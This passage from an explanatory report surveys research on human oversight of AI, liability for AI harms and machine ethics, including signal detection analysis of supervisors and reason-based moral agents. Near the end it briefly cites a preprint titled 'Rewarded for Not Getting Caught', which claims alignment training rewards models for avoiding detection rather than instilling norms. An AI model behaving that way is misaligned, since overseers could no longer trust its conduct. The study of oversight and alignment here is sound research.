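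He would also be to blame, which is why the account needs its fourth condition. The first three match a common view of moral responsibility, on which a person is responsible for something if she can bring about a relevant change in it, knows enough about her situation and is in control of what she does. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The formula fits Herbert's case, since his ignorance kept him from being either responsible or effective.

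It also gives explanations a smaller role than they had in 2021. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder supervisors, from training and motivation to time pressure. One is making the system more understandable, which helps only with epistemic access. Some of the others can backfire. A supervisor who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report after every override, she may stop overriding the system.

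Article 14 seems to cover the four conditions unevenly. The powers to override and to stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the clauses on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, but almost nothing corresponds to intentions. The article requires an understanding of the system's output but does not mention its input, which can matter just as much. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the law singles out automation bias among many psychological problems, and that it lists something as concrete as a stop button alongside something as vague as understanding a system's limitations.

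Their own account is vague too, as they admit. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and they leave open how to determine it. The conditions also nearly restate the goal, because someone who sees a risk, can avert it and wants to will normally do so. The conditions are most useful for diagnosing why oversight fails. If a supervisor keeps missing unfair assessments, the university can ask whether she lacks information, authority, rest or motivation, each of which calls for a different remedy.

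### The case against relying on supervisors

Many researchers doubt that people can oversee AI systems at all. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policy documents on the subject, pointed to the lack of evidence that people and AI systems reliably decide better together than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. When a system rarely fails, it is rational for them to turn their attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad happens for a while, they develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Organisations also often buy AI systems to improve on fallible human experts, then rely on the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

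Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators caught the errors of automated systems in some studies, and that better design can help. They describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one member, the system decides alone; otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. They also argue that it makes no sense to dismiss oversight before saying what effective oversight would be.

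This last point is fair, but it does not answer Green, because a clear definition could just as well show that effective oversight is rare. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a magazine article whose funding note names Langer, Baum and Johann Laux, is gloomier than the 2024 paper. It describes an imaginary hospital tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while the doctors who check it manage 80%, so it is unclear how often they will know which of its diagnoses to reject. In the research the article reviews, human involvement tends on the whole to make AI-based decisions less accurate. There is much stronger evidence that it makes people more willing to accept AI. Patients may therefore trust DocBot more because a doctor signs off its diagnoses, even if this does not improve them. The article calls the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve".

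### Sensitivity and response bias

To improve human oversight, researchers need to know what kind of mistake supervisors make. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to such decisions because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, it mixes up how well someone can tell two states of the world apart with how cautious they are about saying so.

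Each output gives the supervisor some impression that something is wrong. Faulty outputs tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two overlap, so she needs a threshold for flagging an output. Her hit rate is the share of faulty outputs she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she flags. The usual formulas assume that impressions from faulty outputs and impressions from sound ones follow normal curves of equal width. They use a function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84.

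Sensitivity, d' = z(hit rate) - z(false alarm rate), measures the distance between the two curves. A supervisor who flags at random scores 0. Response bias, c = -0.5[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], measures where her threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive if she is reluctant to raise flags and negative if she raises them readily.

In an invented example, a supervisor checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. She flags 80 of the faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so her hit rate is 0.8 and her false alarm rate is 0.1. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and her bias is about 0.22. Of her 170 flags, 80 (47%) are right. The table adds two invented variations with the same sensitivity.

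| Supervisor checking 1,000 outputs | Faulty outputs | Faults caught | False alarms | d' | c | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 80 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 47% |
| She becomes more suspicious | 100 | 95 | 285 | 2.12 | -0.58 | 25% |
| The AI system improves | 10 | 8 | 99 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 7% |

Telling her to be more careful raises the number of faults she catches, but it also adds almost 200 false alarms. The last row is more troubling because more than nine in ten of her interventions are now mistakes, even though she is exactly as good at her job as before. This happens because the system produces so few faulty outputs. If each flag overturns an output, she spoils 99 sound decisions while catching 8 faulty ones.

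An explanation can help supervisors tell good outputs from bad ones, which increases their sensitivity (d'), or it can merely reassure them, which shifts their response criterion (c) so that they flag fewer outputs of both kinds. An experiment that records only how often people follow the system's advice cannot separate these effects.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker's main contribution is to extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which outputs are faulty, and for unfairness that means choosing a standard of fairness. Since these standards can conflict, the same supervisor could have a high hit rate under one and a low hit rate under another. They sort the influences on a supervisor's performance into features of the task, the system and the person, give examples of each, and leave measuring them to future studies.

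Hermanns's group has worked on technical tools to help such supervisors. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) suggest that a program that monitors a system for unfairness could at least alert people to outputs that deserve a closer look. With experience, users might even learn to predict where the system is likely to be unfair. In hiring, a monitor could also set aside the evaluations that are clearly fair, so that the supervisor has fewer to review. Faults would then be more common among the remaining cases, which would help with the signal detection problem in the last row of the table.

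### Whose fault is the crash?

If a second system supports the supervisor by telling her what to do, she may avoid more accidents but no longer be responsible for those that happen. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues, including Langer and Sterz, tested how people in this position see their own responsibility.

They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera. Each video then stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on the participant's group, it left six, four, two or one available and never removed the right answer. But in the tenth round every action led to a crash,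 so that all participants experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

Participants with only one available action felt significantly less responsible for the crash than those in the other three groups (H = 98.87 in a test comparing the groups, p < .001). They also felt they had contributed less to it and had known less. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the assistant improved decisions only when it left a single action. Participants with two or four options did no better than those with all six, so the study found no design that both made people safer and kept them feeling responsible.

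According to the abstract, judgments about the system and the developer did not differ between groups. This is correct for the developer, but the results section includes a significant overall difference for the system (H = 11.35, p < .01), which was between the groups with one and six options. Participants assigned some responsibility to the AI. Faas and colleagues consider this a mistake, because most philosophers reserve moral agency for humans, and think interfaces should discourage it.

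The tenth round makes the main result harder to interpret than Faas and colleagues allow. No choice could have prevented that crash. By the four conditions of 2024, participants with six useless options had no more power to avert it than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. People's sense of responsibility seems to depend on the number of options they are shown at least as much as on their real influence. This makes pseudo-options more dangerous, since an employer could use them to make supervisors blame themselves for accidents they could not have prevented. However, the participants were novices with nothing real at stake, and professional supervisors might judge their influence more accurately.

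### How to test for compliance

An inspector who wants to know whether a company complies with Article 14 therefore cannot just ask its supervisors. Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to check compliance in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, the 2026 revision of their 2025 workshop paper. Veronika Lazar works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

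The cheap way to assess human oversight is to use a checklist. An assessor checks whether supervisors have been trained, whether they know about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. A company could tick every box even if its supervisors never catch a fault. Assessors can instead observe supervisors at work for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. They could also plant known faults and calculate d' from the results. But such studies require expertise and money, their findings may not carry over from hospitals to banks, and nobody knows how often to repeat them as systems and staff change.

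Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That would miss the worst case, useless oversight with perfect paperwork, because the checklist would give a clear result and no experiment would follow. Random tests, or tests after complaints, would be a better safeguard.

Experiments also have limits in assessing fairness, because there is no agreed list of right answers. The 2025 paper raises the question of whether a fairness monitor has succeeded if it detects only one kind of violation, and cites the group's own tool in that context. Without concrete standards, small companies cannot be sure that they comply, and a company with good lawyers can defend almost any arrangement after the fact. Standards bodies are working on the problem. The paper is a position paper and tests neither method.

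Testing individual supervisors may also be too narrow. Langer co-organised a 2025 seminar on oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of the seminar, in which several people at different levels share the task of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a faulty AI report on one patient, a developer watches for a decline in the system's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can insist that the system be retrained. In hiring, the same division of labour could catch group-wide biases that a manager reading explanations one at a time would miss.

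Gaube and colleagues also judge effectiveness by results, specifically how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's data protection authority, EDPS (2025), similarly requires oversight to have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is a tougher standard than the four conditions, which describe only what a supervisor needs. It is also harder to apply, because measuring the reduction requires comparing the same system with and without supervision. A hospital could hardly run the system unsupervised on real patients, so it would have to use past or simulated cases, in which the supervisors know that nobody will get hurt, as in the drone experiment.

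## Liability, machine ethics and alignment: Borges, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Baum, 2021 to 2026

Georg Borges and Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil, the two lawyers among the ten researchers, study who should bear the loss when an AI system, even a well-supervised one, harms someone, and what the victim should have to prove. Kevin Baum, who has also written on oversight with Langer and Hermanns, has turned to which norms an AI system should follow and how to make it follow them.

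Borges still headed his institute in Saarbrücken in May 2026, when he gave the Heidelberg talk *KI-Werkzeuge im Jurastudium* (Borges 2026). He was a judge at the higher regional court in Hamm from 2012 to 2015 and a member of the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies from 2018 to 2020, according to his Tokyo talk *The legal framework for AI in the European Union* (Borges 2025). He also led a simulated trial about contracts that AI systems conclude without human involvement. Real judges, lawyers and expert witnesses worked on the case for months. A similar case was about a decade away from reaching a real court, according to an estimate in idw's press release *Labor für KI-Recht*.

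### Borges: the party that controls the risk should pay

Traditionally, people are liable for damage they caused on purpose or through carelessness. This works badly for a system that learns, because it can do harm even if everyone who built and used it was careful. In *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, a book chapter from around 2021, Borges concludes that lawmakers should add strict liability in the narrow sense of causal liability, which makes a party pay for damage its system caused, whether or not anyone made a mistake. German law already treats the keeper of a car roughly this way, and the chapter also discusses the old rules for people who keep animals.

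Borges would make the system's operator liable on this ground. The producer should be liable in the same way only if it plays the central role in controlling the risk instead of the operator. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot knocks over a patient. The hospital would be liable if it decides where and how fast the robot drives and who supervises it. If the manufacturer steers the whole fleet remotely and the hospital can do little except switch the robot on, liability would fall on the manufacturer.

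The rule makes sense because the party in control is usually best able to prevent the next accident. It is harder to apply when control is divided, such as when the hospital chose a crowded corridor and the manufacturer had retrained the robot's object detector the week before. The patient might then need inside information to find out whom to sue.

Opacity also makes proof difficult. Under fault-based liability, the patient must show that somebody made a mistake and that it led to her fall. The evidence lies in software and records she cannot see, and even the manufacturer may not know why the robot failed to detect her. Under causal liability, she does not have to prove a mistake, but she still has to prove that the robot caused her injury. That is easy after a collision but would be much harder for April, the rejected applicant in the 2022 argument about responsibility, who would have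 to show that she would have got the job without the system's ranking. A system that records what it does gives a court at least some evidence to examine, so the report of the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, on which Borges sat, has a section on "logging by design" beside those on strict liability for operators and producers.

### What the EU adopted and what it dropped

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One would have made it easier to prove fault when a high-risk AI system caused damage, through rebuttable presumptions and disclosure of evidence. Meyer and Krumm (2025) report that the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. They also point out that the EU AI Act creates no civil liability, though courts can use the duties it lists to decide how careful a company should have been. For example, a hospital that ignored the rules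 on human oversight might lose a negligence case for that reason.

The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 23 October 2024, which came into force that December. It makes producers liable for defective products regardless of fault. According to Latham & Watkins' *Neue EU Produkthaftungsrichtlinie tritt in Kraft* (2024), it now covers digital products, including AI systems, and lowers the burden of proof.

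According to Ebert (2025), a claimant who can sufficiently support her claim may demand relevant evidence from the defendant. The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds this evidence, if the product violates safety requirements or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, and the claimant can then argue from likelihood rather than certainty. Producers can rebut these presumptions.

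Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In June 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* (van Hövell, 2026) still presented the German version as a government draft.

The directive solves part of the patient's problem but does less than Borges wants. It applies to producers, while the hospital, as operator, remains subject to national rules. It also still requires a defect, and Borges does not consider every misbehaviour of a system a defect. A robot that is as safe as current technology allows could injure one patient in a million. Its manufacturer might then rebut the presumption, and if the hospital was also careful, the patient would receive no compensation.

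The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German justice ministries, considered this acceptable and saw no need for new forms of strict liability for producers or operators of AI. It acknowledged that opacity, autonomy and the capacity to learn make things difficult for victims, but wanted to deal with this through the law of evidence. That is a good answer to opacity, since a presumption helps victims who cannot establish the facts, but it does not help the patient in an accident where the facts are clear and nobody was at fault. The disagreement is therefore about who should bear such a loss. Borges has the stronger argument about commercial operators, who profit from the system and can insure against its accidents, but the case is less obvious for a private person with a robot lawnmower.

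### Sesing-Wagenpfeil: matching legal terms to explanations

In 2021 Sesing-Wagenpfeil published an article on how much transparency the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires in automated decisions. When he gave the interview *Let's Talk AI with Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil* (Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Steffen 2025), he still worked at Borges's institute and had a one-year post as a deputy assistant professor at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

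His main argument is that lawyers and developers of XAI methods need "match-making". Lawyers apply legal provisions to facts, but when an AI system is opaque, even computer scientists do not know some of those facts. XAI methods can supply information about the system, but no one has worked out which methods can help answer which legal questions. For instance, a list of the features that influenced a ranking does not by itself show whether the employer discriminated.

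The wording of a provision can decide how much explanation each side needs. Sesing-Wagenpfeil points out that a rule that applies "if x" and a rule that applies "except for not x" are logically equivalent, but the second can reverse the burden of proof. For example, one law might make an employer liable if its hiring system discriminated, and another might make it liable unless the system did not. April has to prove discrimination under the first law, while the employer has to disprove it under the second. If nobody can explain the system, April therefore loses under the first and wins under the second, so the choice of wording matters much more when a system is opaque. The wording also affects which explanation would help, because the employer would need evidence about how the system treats applicants in general, whereas April might get far with a single telling comparison.

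Working with psychologists changed his mind about trust. He used to think that the law should often maximise it, but he now wants the law to adopt the idea of calibrated trust, because a supervisor who trusts a system too much defeats the purpose of supervision. He cites a talk about an experiment in which the quality of explanations changed how readily people overruled a system, without making their decisions more accurate. Some rejected correct recommendations because the explanation was weak.

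He doubts that lawmakers can simply copy ethical principles into statutes, since the principles are often vague and do not fit legal systems. But the law is often vague too. Engineers who ask him which rule applies to their product may learn that there isn't one, and that they won't be liable if they take reasonable care. He proposes that lawyers and engineers write technical standards together, which would give engineers guidance and lawyers a checklist for spotting faulty products.

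### Baum's path after the university

Baum moved to DFKI in January 2023 as deputy head of a new department for neuro-mechanistic modelling. On 1 December 2023 he became head of CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, which had opened that September. DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre* describes the centre's aim as technology with guarantees of trustworthiness. The centre also advises companies, standards bodies and politicians in the region. Baum completed his doctorate in philosophy at the end of March 2024, according to his university page, *Kevin Baum*.

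Baum now sits on CERTAIN's executive board and leads DFKI's research group Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME). According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Dr Kevin Baum*, he has also been a research associate in Oxford since June 2026, working with Johann Laux on how to put Article 14 of the EU AI Act into practice. On the website of Hermanns's group, Baum wrote that he would always be associated with his old colleagues, if only because of their ethics lecture and EIS.

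In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum* (Baum and Steffen), Baum worries less about superintelligence than about a few corporations gathering too much power and governments misusing AI. He thinks goodwill and ethical guidelines will not prevent this, so he calls for "hard regulation" that lawmakers can adapt quickly. He would also like a permanent non-profit infrastructure for AI systems that serve the public, because such projects tend to end when their funding does. Unlike some philosophers, he thinks people can properly trust an AI system, much as they trust an institution. Steffen asked both Baum and Hermanns to rate their expectations of AI progress on a ten-point scale. Baum expected 7 or 8, which has held up better than Hermanns's forecast.

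More recently, Baum has criticised how companies train their models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, a preprint by Baum, Binkytė and three others. They deny in the preprint's subtitle that alignment training can instil norms. If they are right, developers need another way to get norms into a system, and Baum has been working on one since 2024.

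### What "aligned" can mean

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to the aims, values or norms they ought to follow. Different fields mean different things by the term, and Baum (2025) distinguishes these meanings along three dimensions in *Disentangling AI Alignment*. The first is the aim, such as safety, legality or ethical conduct. The second is the scope, which may cover only the outcomes a system produces or also how it produces them. The third is the constituency, meaning whether the norms that count are those of an individual or a group.

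Suppose, for example, that the developer of a chatbot that supports psychotherapy wants it to act ethically, forbids it to deceive patients even for their own good, and takes its standards from the therapists' profession. Its aim is ethical conduct, its scope includes execution as well as outcomes, and its constituency is collective. A rival chatbot that does whatever makes each patient feel better by that patient's own standards is also aligned, but in another sense. Both developers could advertise an "aligned" product without realizing that they mean different things by the word. The taxonomy makes such misunderstandings easier to spot, but it does not determine which chatbot should be built.

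### Adding up moral judgments

When an AI system is meant to align with a group of people, its members may disagree. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, compare two ways of dealing with this. Researchers in machine ethics usually combine moral considerations, such as several values or the uncertain effects of an action, while researchers in value alignment tend to combine the views of many people. The second approach, social aggregation, looks more modest because developers seem to leave the moral questions to the public.

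Baum and Slavkovik argue that it only moves the moral questions somewhere else, often out of sight. They illustrate this with an invented case in which three experts must decide whether the therapy chatbot should warn someone a patient has threatened. The experts agree that it should do so only if the threat is serious and a warning would help.

| Expert | Is the threat serious? | Would a warning help? | Should the chatbot warn? |
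|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The chatbot issues no warning if the developer counts the experts' votes on the conclusion, but it does if the developer counts their votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from those. The experts' answers are the same in both cases, so what happens to the threatened person depends on the method, and a vote among the three cannot settle which method to use. The developer has also chosen which experts to ask and given them equal weight.

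Asking more people doesn't remove these choices. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, predicted such judgments accurately but showed systematic biases. A hidden moral choice may still be reasonable, and social aggregation has the advantage of involving many people. The argument is strongest against developers who present the result as neutral.

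### Agents that act on reasons

German road traffic law already has a rule that covers a small part of machine ethics, which Borges quoted in Tokyo. When an autonomous car cannot avoid all harm, its accident-prevention system must take into account how important the threatened interests are, but must not weigh human lives by personal characteristics. Baum and his colleagues want agents that can handle such conflicts in general and give their reasons.

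Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding or punishing what it does. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues add a separate set of normative reasons, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. They object that a reward for moral behaviour would presuppose a numerical measure of moral quality and leave the agent's actions without an explicit justification.

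Each reason is a rule X → φ, where X is a morally relevant fact and φ is a type of action that the fact supports. The rules are defeasible, meaning that each normally holds but a stronger one can override it. A partial order ranks the rules by priority and may leave some pairs unranked.

The facts of a situation trigger certain rules. A triggered rule is defeated if another triggered rule ranks above it and requires something incompatible. The agent looks for a consistent set of triggered, undefeated rules, and the actions they require are its duties. If two such rules clash and neither ranks above the other, more than one set qualifies, and the agent picks one at random. It then pursues its ordinary goals using only actions that fit its duties.

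The 2024 paper illustrates this with an agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The agent should wait if someone is on the bridge, because crossing would push them into the water, and it should rescue anyone who is drowning. If a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone in the water, the agent cannot do both.

The same method works for confidentiality. Jahn and colleagues use a therapy assistant as their example, while stressing that they do not endorse a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. Suppose that the assistant starts with two unranked rules:

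- r1: the patient said this in confidence → keep it secret
- r2: the patient threatens to hurt someone → warn that person

A patient confides that he is going to attack his brother. Both rules apply, but the assistant cannot both keep the secret and give the warning. Since neither rule ranks above the other, it chooses at random. If it stays silent, a human "moral judge" then tells it that it should have warned the brother because of the threat. The assistant already has that rule, so it only moves r2 above r1 and will give a warning next time. If it had lacked the rule, it would also have added it.

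Another patient confides that he will kick his brother's dustbin. The assistant warns the brother, and the judge objects that the threat was trivial. The assistant adds r3 (the threat is trivial → keep it secret) and ranks it above r2.

| Facts in the case | Ranking at that point | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | None | Keep the secret |
| Confidence and threat | None | Either, chosen at random |
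| Confidence and threat | r2 above r1 | Warn |
| Confidence and trivial threat | r3 above r2, r2 above r1 | Keep the secret |

This resembles the way people teach each other morals, by objecting to particular acts and giving a reason. It also leaves a record that others can dispute. A hospital can read that the assistant ranks responding to a threat above keeping a secret, and can change that ranking. It could not do this if the preference were encoded only in billions of parameters.

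But the method depends heavily on the judge's choice of words. If the judge had objected to the second warning only because the conversation was confidential, the assistant would have had to rank r1 above r2 as well as r2 above r1, which is impossible in a consistent order. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. The dustbin case suggests that the problem will arise even when the judge's views are perfectly consistent, if the reasons given are incomplete. The assistant must also be able to recognise a trivial threat. In the 2024 paper, it receives the morally relevant facts already labelled, along with information about which steps carry out which type of action. With a real patient, telling a threat from a figure of speech may be the assistant's hardest task.

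Lisa Dargasz developed the approach further in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which describes agents that recognise reasons, infer obligations from them and are bound to act accordingly. GRACE, the 2026 design by Jahn and colleagues, keeps an AI agent's moral reasoning separate from its pursuit of goals. They report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, but have not yet done a proper empirical evaluation.

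### Who supplies the reasons?

An agent of this kind is only as good as the reasons it receives. A racist moral judge, for example, could teach a hiring system a consistent ranking. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the agent's reasons support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. The hiring system's actions would be only internally justified, and nothing in its logic would show this.

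Jahn and colleagues answer that the moral adviser, as they now call the judge, could be a user or overseer, an expert committee, a set of norms for the field, or a mixture of these. The norms might come from public deliberation. In each case, the adviser has the final say. This is more a list of candidates than a solution, because a patient, an ethics committee and a professional code may rank confidentiality differently, and somebody then has to combine their answers, which is the aggregation problem again.

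Baum's group at DFKI, Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME), starts from the premise that there are no universally accepted criteria of moral correctness, and aims for decisions that are as well justified as possible. The goal in the 2024 paper is likewise to choose actions that someone can justify, leaving aside what is right in a dilemma. This aim is defensible, since people in responsible positions seldom achieve more. It also has an advantage over training on ratings, where the same choices exist but nobody can identify them.

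It would also make liability easier to settle, because whoever ranks the reasons controls much of the risk. By Borges's test, a manufacturer that fixed the ranking at the factory would be a natural candidate for strict liability. If a hospital committee had ranked keeping secrets above responding to threats, the hospital could hardly tell the injured brother to seek compensation from the manufacturer.
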